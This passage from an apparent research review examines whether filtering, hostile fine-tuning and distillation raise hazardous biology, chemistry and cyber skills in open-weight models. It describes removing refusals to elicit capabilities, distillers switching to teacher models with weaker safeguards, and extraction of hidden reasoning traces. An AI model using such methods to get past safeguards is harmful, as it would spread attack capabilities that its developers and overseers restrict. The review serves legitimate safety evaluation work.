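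Data is easier to get for protein models than for language models. The protein study leaves out the cost of data, but public databases hold protein sequences in a standard format, so computing may still be most of the cost of retraining a sequence model. For a language model, somebody has to collect accurate text on the subject, and some laboratory know-how may never have been written down. Maiwald and colleagues note that their 50-dollar estimate assumes a suitable dataset is ready, and that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Filtering is most effective against an attacker who lacks the data, so its value depends partly on controls on pathogen data.

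It is unknown how much specialist text it would take to retrain a much larger language model. If retraining always took the same share of pretraining as in *Deep Ignorance*, a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, like Reflection AI's Beam, would need about 13 billion tokens of specialist text. That is more than forty times what O'Brien and colleagues used, and that much text may not exist on a narrow hazardous subject. If retraining always took about 300 million tokens, a larger model would need no more data than theirs did. Nobody has trained filtered language models large enough to find out which is closer to the truth.

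### Filtering in a model people can download

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about three trillion parameters, and said it had removed cybersecurity material from training to limit misuse. It also published a measurement of the effect, which developers rarely do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material included and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3.

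Without filtering, the new training would have added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score. With filtering, it added 47.7, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. Filtering also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but only from 9.5 to 19 percent.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages, a round of further training on general text and the reinforcement learning that followed, but kept general coding tasks in both. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was already in the weights, so this was not a test of pretraining data filtering as O'Brien and colleagues studied it.

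Coding is also harder to filter than virology. Exploiting a flaw takes some specialist knowledge, but it also takes skill at reading unfamiliar code and working through a long task, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A filter can remove documents about attacks without removing the general ability that makes attacks possible. The small effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence about filtering biology text out of a model's training data from the start.

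AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that it did not want to release open weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. That is a more modest goal than making the model bad at hacking, and outside tests are consistent with it. In July, CAISI and AISI had found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. After the new weights came out in November, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. These tests differ from July's, but a filtered open-weight model had reached the level of a leading closed model from a few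 months earlier.

By early December, nobody appeared to have published an experiment on how easily further training restores the skill that Moonshot's filtering removed. Outsiders would struggle to interpret such an experiment, because Moonshot published the filtered weights but not the version trained without filtering. If further training raised the test score, they couldn't tell whether it had restored the missing skill or taught the model something that neither version knew. Moonshot also reported that an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so people could already download a model that did better than the filtered one without any retraining.

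## How far targeted training has raised skills in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Unlearning and filtering are meant to keep hazardous skills low. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, released by Wallace and colleagues in August 2025, looked at how far a skilled and well-funded attacker could raise such skills once the weights were public. No developer appears to have published a fuller test of this kind since. The scores are for a 2025 model, and anyone who trained a current model in the same way would start from a much higher level.

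The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, mostly with reinforcement learning. That model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning before release, so they expected particular skills to improve without a dramatic change in general ability.

### gpt-oss in biology

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The table compares the trained model with human experts and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

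| Task | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss compared with experts | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer long-form questions about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Choose answers that depend on unwritten know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Find the error in a published lab procedure | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Find the error in an expert's own unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

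The 80 percent expert score is for the answers that experts gave most often, while the last two expert figures are for an expert at the 80th percentile. On the know-how test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, and every model OpenAI tested did better than that. Whether gpt-oss had reached expert level on this test therefore depends on whether that level is set at 80 or 63 percent.

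The biggest rise was on the long-form questions, from zero to above the expert figure, but the model scored zero only because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals only on this test. They attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to ending refusals and to web browsing, so browsing probably explains most of the gain on the other three tests.

The original gpt-oss could already browse the web, and the training made it better at this. Better searching would help an attacker, but it is a general skill, and a model can find an answer online without learning any biology.

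Finding errors in lab procedures was the hardest task. In early experiments the model was furthest behind experts on this task, so the team added training aimed at it, but the trained model still fell short of experts. On the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss was already significantly better than the rival open-weight models before the training, and it remained so afterward.

The team also tried using more computing on each question, by having the model answer it many times and taking the most common answer. Voting corrects scattered mistakes, because the wrong answers split the vote, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time. The scores did not improve, which suggests that most of the errors were consistent, such as those caused by gaps in knowledge.

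SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, ran four outside tests covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. On average, the trained versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Two newer competing models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. On three of the four tasks in OpenAI's own tests, at least one competing model came close to the trained gpt-oss without extra training.

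OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, the models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that this partial filtering brought no easy safety benefit, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

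This is a weak test of filtering, because removing half of a source still leaves many of its facts, especially those that several documents repeat. The team acknowledges that adding back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out completely might raise the scores further.

### gpt-oss in cybersecurity

Similar effort in cybersecurity achieved very little. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on held-out professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's.

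A second test required models to chain several steps together in five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The team expected that a security professional could solve all five, but without hints every model, including o3, scored zero. This shows that the models were far from able to carry out a complete attack alone, though the test was too hard to reveal small improvements.

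The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, a forerunner of o3, but its scores did not improve. Rewording the solutions in gpt-oss's own style did not help either, so the difference in writing style probably wasn't the problem. Nothing else they tried raised scores by more than four percentage points.

The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. This estimate is rough because it extends a fitted curve well beyond the measured results. Someone searching open-source code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would risk being noticed.

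According to Wallace and colleagues, the gain was small partly because the two changes that had helped most in biology had no effect here. The original model never refused the security tasks, and browsing was rarely useful. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of runs, and browsing found something helpful in only 4 percent.

Most of the failures also came from mistakes that had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar long tasks, so practice on security challenges added little.

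### What the gpt-oss study could have missed

The training set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which matter a great deal in actual attacks. Some confidence intervals were several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them. One recommendation concerned the test on published lab procedures. An earlier version of this test had overstated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on all the models.

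That correction mattered because o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. An inflated score on the fourth, the published-procedure test, could have made a model appear to beat the experts on all four.

METR also asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert baselines it must beat, and was less satisfied with the response. OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not how OpenAI concluded from them that gpt-oss stayed below High.

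OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

The study also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and releases the new weights. Such a company could have good data, skilled staff and no bad intentions, but others could build on its model.

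### Smaller models that did improve at security

Researchers at Amazon Web Services have reported much larger gains in cybersecurity from very little data. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Qwen models on 486 successful attempts by two other open-weight models at practice challenges. They then tested the Qwen models on 323 other challenges. The table shows the percentage that each model solved per attempt, before and after training.

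| Model size (parameters) | High-school level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| 14 billion | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| 32 billion | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |

Every model improved on every test. Training helped about as much as moving up one model size, since the trained 14-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 32-billion one, and the trained 8-billion model came close to the untrained 14-billion one.

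The largest model's gain of 9.9 points amounts to about 32 more challenges solved. Half of these were at high-school level, and the model still failed about nine in ten of the university-level challenges. At professional level, it solved seven challenges out of 40, up from two. With so few challenges, that score of 17.5 percent has a standard error of about six points.

The trained 32-billion-parameter model also scored slightly higher than the better of its two teachers, which scored 30.3 percent. By the gap-recovered formula, the trained model recovered 119 percent of the gap. Its lead is only about five challenges and could be luck, but a student can in principle outperform its teacher because it trains only on the teacher's successes.

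Zhuo and colleagues report that the largest model's score rose almost in a straight line as they added examples. This trend probably doesn't continue for long. An earlier project trained the same models on 9,464 synthetic attempts, nearly twenty times as many, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 33.4 percent, only 1.5 points more. The synthetic attempts may each have been less useful, though, because nobody had checked them by running them.

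A correct flag doesn't guarantee a sound method either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that this kind of training accepts any attempt that produced the flag, without checking how. If a teacher model used a shortcut that works only in practice challenges, the student may learn it. The student would then score higher on similar challenges without getting any better at attacking real software.

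### Why the security results differ

OpenAI used its most effective training methods, yet raised security scores less than the Amazon researchers did. The main reason is probably that the Qwen models had more to gain. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22.0 percent of the challenges, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, solved 39.0 percent without this training. Training on the 486 examples closed 58 percent of that gap.

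The models' earlier training supports the same conclusion. Zhuo and colleagues say that open models do badly at these challenges because they lack training on tasks that take many steps. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed because it handled long tasks poorly, despite extensive training on them. The examples may therefore have taught the Qwen models mostly to work through long tasks with tools, which gpt-oss had largely learned already. If so, much of the Qwen models' gain is in general ability, and training on ordinary programming tasks might have produced part of it.

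Gpt-oss also had less room to improve by training on its teacher's solutions. After training, it scored only three points below o3 on the professional challenges. If the predecessor of o3 that supplied the solutions was about as good as o3, gpt-oss could have matched it and the improvement would still have been hard to distinguish from chance.

The difficulty of the tests explains only part of the difference. The Qwen models made half of their gain on high-school challenges, where OpenAI couldn't report its trained model's results because it had trained on them. But the largest Qwen model also improved on professional-level challenges.

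The two teams also scored attempts differently. Zhuo and colleagues report how often a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in 12 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹²

Suppose training doubles a model's chance of solving a challenge in one attempt from 20 to 40 percent. The single-attempt score rises by 20 points, but the 12-attempt score rises only from 93 to 99.8 percent. If the chance instead doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the single-attempt score rises by only 2 points, while the 12-attempt score rises from 22 to 39 percent. OpenAI's 12-attempt measure is therefore good at detecting progress on very hard challenges but poor at detecting greater reliability on ones the model could already sometimes solve.

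OpenAI's result is therefore fairly good evidence that training let gpt-oss solve few challenges it couldn't solve before, but weaker evidence that training didn't make it more reliable. Reliability could matter to an attacker who gets only one or two chances on a live system. Training gpt-oss and a Qwen model on the same examples and scoring each model both ways would give a clearer comparison, but nobody seems to have done this.

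### Ordinary chemistry

Published work on chemistry is mostly about useful skills, such as designing drug molecules. The best-documented example is ether0, a model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, started with an open-weight model of 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. They trained it, mostly by reinforcement learning, on 640,730 problems of 18 kinds, such as predicting the product of a reaction or changing a molecule to make it dissolve more easily. They released ether0's weights.

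The problems were hard for general models. On many of the 18 kinds of problem, DeepSeek's R1 answered fewer than 1 percent correctly. After training, ether0 had the highest accuracy of the models tested on every kind of problem that required writing out a molecule or reaction. Its advantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions about properties such as smell, where it scored 50.1 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2 percent. The researchers think this is partly because they had far fewer multiple-choice questions to train on.

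The ether0 paper also reports that the model beat human experts at designing molecules. The experts were four contractors who could use a drawing program but couldn't search the web or databases. Working chemists would normally use both, so the comparison probably understates how well chemists can do.

ether0 learned to predict reactions from far less data than an established specialist program. It reached 70 percent accuracy after 46,000 examples, while the specialist program had reached 64.1 percent with nearly 480,000. When the ether0 team retrained that program on their own smaller dataset, its accuracy stayed below 30 percent.

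Narayanan and colleagues present this comparison as evidence that reasoning models learn efficiently, but it can't separate the value of reasoning from the value of pretraining. The Mistral model underlying ether0 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including a lot of chemistry, while the specialist program was trained from scratch.

In an experiment that better isolates the effect of reasoning, the team trained a second model on the same problems and answers without the written reasoning. The model trained with reasoning did better on most kinds of problem. It had a large advantage when a molecule had to satisfy several conditions at once, but no clear advantage at completing a partial molecule. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can propose an answer, check it against the conditions and try again.

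It is less plausible here than it was for mathematics that the training simply brought out what the Mistral model already knew. Accuracy on many chemistry problems started very low and rose over tens of thousands of examples, whereas hidden skills in the password experiments often came back after a single demonstration. Ether0 is good evidence that a large amount of training can teach a finished model new specialist skills, but it doesn't show that a few hundred expert solutions could do the same.

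During training, ether0 lost the Mistral model's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation, and the researchers don't expect it to do well outside the organic molecules they trained it on. It can answer a well-defined question about a molecule, but it would be a poor assistant for a long project.

### Hazardous chemistry

There is very little public evidence on whether fine-tuning raises hazardous chemistry skills. OpenAI's safety framework treats biological and chemical risks as one category, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High level in that category. The published scores behind that conclusion come from the eight tests in the gpt-oss study, four from OpenAI and four from SecureBio, which all concern biology.

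Other sources add little about chemistry. WMDP includes chemistry questions, but the main unlearning experiments used only its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's filtering study reports one combined figure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions "strong chemistry capabilities", but this describes a released model, not the effect of further training.

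Ether0's scores make it plausible that similar training would also improve a model's reasoning about dangerous molecules, since the same chemistry applies to them. But Ether0 doesn't fill the gap, because all of its problems have answers that fit on a line of text and none tests practical laboratory work.

### The three fields compared

| Field and model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, gpt-oss | Reinforcement learning with web browsing | Passed experts on one of four tests, mainly by no longer refusing |
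| Cybersecurity, gpt-oss | 264 practice challenges | Change within the margin of error |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen (32 billion) | 486 successful attempts | From 22.0 to 31.9 percent |
| Ordinary chemistry, Mistral (24 billion) | 640,730 problems | Ahead of general models on written answers |

The results don't support a simple ranking of the fields by how easily training raises skills, because the starting models differed. Gpt-oss was a strong model that its developer had already trained heavily, while the Qwen and Mistral models were smaller and had more room to improve. Gpt-oss might have improved less than ether0 did if it had been trained on chemistry, and a small model might have improved more than gpt-oss did if it had been trained on biology.

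The fields differ in how easily a computer can check an answer. In capture-the-flag security exercises, it only has to check whether the model found the flag, a hidden string of text. In chemistry, a program can check many answers, which let Narayanan and colleagues train on hundreds of thousands of problems. They consider science well suited to reasoning models because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

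No program can check most advice about a failed laboratory experiment, so someone has to repeat the experiment or ask an expert. OpenAI needed scientists with PhDs to write its 52 unpublished procedures and the errors in them. Checked examples of practical biology are therefore expensive, which may be one reason gpt-oss improved less at finding errors in procedures than at answering written questions.

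In security, too, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a large collection of tests in which a model's knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend. Scores in a field can therefore rise on one kind of test and stay the same on another. Whether either kind predicts real harm is a separate question.

### Developers' tests in 2026

Few studies like OpenAI's have followed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

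Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since reported a similar result for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that it released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Versions trained not to refuse gave no new uplift in cybersecurity or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

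This test was much more limited than OpenAI's. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the versions with suppressed refusals were meant to estimate "latent capability", or what the model could already do. They correspond to the first of OpenAI's two models, which had only stopped refusing. The company did not train Inkling further in biology or security, so its study gives little evidence of what skills an attacker could add. The company also published no scores for these versions, so nobody can compare them with gpt-oss.

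The conclusion about added risk is still plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model available. According to the model card, it scored 63.8 percent on a test of long command-line tasks, compared with 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2. An attacker who could download either would probably choose GLM-5.2 for such tasks, and no comparable fine-tuning study of GLM-5.2 appears to be public.

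The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before a developer releases weights, because ordinary tests show only the minimum a model can do. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Thinking Machines Lab lists the same problem among its open questions in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, and asks how far safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or effort.

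GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist security model that OpenAI launched in August 2026, gives another hint about targeted training. It refuses security researchers' requests far less often than OpenAI's general models do. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity but below Critical, the same rating as the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol.

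The Next Web reports that the specialist was better than Sol at a narrow offensive task but worse at discovering flaws and writing reports. OpenAI attributed the weaker results to shorter, less detailed write-ups. Sol also scored higher on a standard test of exploiting flaws, although its lead shrank when both models could take twice as many steps. The specialist was a commercial product, not an attempt to find the worst case, but its mixed results resemble those for gpt-oss, where specialist training added little to a strong general model.

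General models have improved greatly since the gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI's team rated none of them High in cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. By late September, OpenAI (2026) had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

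Those models are closed, but the strongest open-weight models were only months behind them on several security tests. If the gpt-oss experiment were repeated on one of these open-weight models, targeted training might again add only a few points. The trained model could still be far more dangerous than any version of gpt-oss, because most of its skill would have come from the developer's general training.

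## Do hazardous skills pass from frontier models through their outputs?

An open-weight model gets most of its skill from general training, which may include answers from another company's closed model. Training on such answers is called distillation, and American developers call it illicit or adversarial when another company covertly collects their models' outputs and trains on them without permission. Safeguards prevent most users from accessing a closed model's strongest biology and security skills. If an open-weight model learns those skills from the closed model's outputs, anyone can download a model that has them.

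Some people expect a student model trained on a frontier model's outputs to acquire its teacher's general reasoning but not its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying a frontier model's core capabilities without its safety measures could put powerful, unprotected models into use. Others expect that a student cannot learn what its teacher refuses to show, so a well-guarded teacher would produce a student that programs well but is poor at cyberattacks.

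A teacher model's safeguards are unlikely to pass to its student, because a student learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and a developer collecting good answers has no reason to keep those. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which distilled models often lost their teachers' safety training. Whether the student helps with an attack then depends on what its own developer does.

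The harder question is how much of a hazardous skill is general. Suppose an attack takes ten general steps, such as reading code or recovering from an error, and two specialist steps that the teacher never demonstrates. The student gets each general step right 80 percent of the time and each specialist step right half the time:

chance of success = 0.8¹⁰ × 0.5² ≈ 2.7 percent

If distillation raises the student's reliability on general steps to 95 percent, its chance of success rises to 15 percent, more than five times as high as before, although the teacher's outputs contained nothing hazardous. But even with perfect general skill, its chance of success would be only 25 percent until it learned the specialist steps. Both expectations can therefore be partly right about the same model. Real tasks don't divide so neatly into general and specialist steps, and a student that reasons better may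 also work out some of the specialist steps.

### What the laboratories collected

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covert distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed nearly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

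The campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to write replies on politically sensitive subjects that would get past censors. Anthropic warned that illicit distillation could spread capabilities useful for bioweapons and cyberattacks, but it did not list virology, chemistry or offensive security among the skills these laboratories tried to copy. Its account is evidence that they copied general skills, and Anthropic inferred the danger from that.

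The account also measures what the laboratories collected rather than what their models learned. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called the impact of the campaigns "very mixed". It argued that distillation can bring very large gains where a laboratory has no training pipeline of its own, but that most distillation is rather benign, such as using a strong model to process and refine existing data.

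The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
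| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |

Some of the growth may come from better detection, and not every exchange is a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were requests from its own customers that it quietly passed to Claude instead of answering with a Kimi model.

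Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China, so it has a stake in how people interpret these figures. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

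Some of the strongest fears concern models that the laboratories do not seem to have distilled. The American think tank CNAS (2026) worries about Chinese models replicating the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

### Evidence that dangerous skills pass too

The September report also includes a more direct finding from Anthropic's own research, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or security even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This matches the first expectation. However, Anthropic published no scores with this finding and described no comparison models, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect is large.

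*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports the only published figure for hazardous chemistry. Training an open model on harmless-looking frontier model outputs closed about 40 percent of the performance gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model. Training directly on harmful data closed more of the gap.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes OpenAI's experiment in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Two student models started from the same base model. One trained on the exact reasoning of a teacher at the level of OpenAI's Astra, and the other on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O'Shei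 (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the training tasks covered coding and defensive security, and that the first student had the advantage after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

So the benefit of traces, which earlier studies found in mathematics and web browsing, extends to security. But the experiment compares two kinds of training data, which isn't enough to show how much either student improved from its starting point. It also used security tasks that the teacher was willing to do, so it didn't test the harder case, where the teacher refuses to help with the subject.

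OpenAI's earlier, similar attempt with gpt-oss failed, probably because the teacher model was only slightly better than its student. An Astra-level teacher could pass on much more.

### A laboratory that wanted the security skills

The best-documented attempt to copy a hazardous skill is Z.ai's. According to Anthropic, the company targeted the cyber capabilities of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which it used mainly to grade the other model's answers. It chose these two specifically because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

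Fable's refusals had the effect described in the second expectation. But a distiller needs only one capable teacher model that will answer, so one company's strict safeguards achieve much less if a competitor's are looser.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states that Z.ai distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. It is unknown how much of the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came from US models, because nobody outside Z.ai can compare it with a version trained without those models' outputs.

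### How well Kimi K3 could attack

Supporters of the second expectation can point to Kimi K3, which seemed strong in general but much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights.

One test used 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript to measure how far models got towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best US models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. If we treat the flaws as independent trials, a model with a true success rate of 7 percent could score zero by chance, but one with a rate near 50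 percent would almost certainly not.

The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 11 but well behind the best US models. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference in steps probably understates the difference in skill.

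Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most capable US models did so in six and seven. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since its designers had built in a route to the end, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

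Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so refusals don't explain the low scores. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models. Ordinary users would face those safeguards, so the difference in what people can get from the two kinds of model is smaller than the difference in ability.

### Did the teacher's refusals hold Kimi K3 back?

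The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the pattern. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, the data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Kimi K3 could then match Claude on ordinary tests but fall behind on exploits.

Kimi K3 could plausibly have acquired hazardous skills from Claude's outputs, but that depends on how much of its training came from Claude, which outsiders don't know. The White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but it says the Moonshot campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable in Anthropic's report was by Z.ai.

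A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was generally behind closed models. AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and The Decoder itself says the new results fit that estimate. A model several months behind will do worse on difficult exploits whether or not it was trained on a stronger model's outputs.

The contrast between strong general scores and weak hacking scores may also come partly from the difficulty of the tests. If a score is the chance of solving a task, the US models' 76.2 percent means odds of 3.2 to 1 and Kimi K3's 32.2 percent means odds of 0.47 to 1, so the US models' odds were about 6.7 times as high. On an easier test where Kimi K3 scored 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, the same advantage would put the US models at 98 percent. The gap would fall from 44 points to 8 without any special weakness in security. The conversion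 is rough because the exploit test gives partial credit, but it shows why gaps on tests of different difficulty can't be compared directly.

Moonshot may also have done less specialised training than its American competitors. Its later results make this more likely. Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's exploit tasks after more training, even though Moonshot had removed security material from that training. If missing examples of attacks had been the main obstacle, the training should have helped much less. However, Moonshot could have included new outputs from other models in it, so these results don't rule out distillation.

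If refusals by its teacher, Claude, explain why Kimi K3 lags, it should be furthest behind on tasks that Claude refuses and close to Claude on equally difficult tasks that Claude performs. If Kimi K3 is simply behind in general, the gaps on both kinds of task should be similar. A laboratory could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a student on the same teacher, one with the teacher's safeguards on and one with them off, and testing both on hazardous and harmless tasks. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a general lag and less specialised training are together enough to explain Kimi K3's results.

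### Hiding and rewriting the reasoning

Developers have responded mainly by protecting reasoning traces, the most useful part of an output for training a student model. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful. OpenAI also shows its customers summaries. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first observed in early July, to extract the reasoning behind these summaries. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into its databases.

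According to O’Shei, OpenAI has since reported that the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra in an internal test. 新智元 reports that OpenAI used six AI models as attackers in its internal testing. Outsiders with other methods might succeed more often, so the real rate could be higher.

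Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest customers. O’Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, sometimes before it does something destructive. Hartman and colleagues add that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important logical steps.

An alternative is to show a trace that people can read but student models learn little from. Ma and colleagues had another model rewrite a teacher's traces while keeping the answers correct. The rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning better. The method would therefore be useful against a well-equipped laboratory, whose students are strong.

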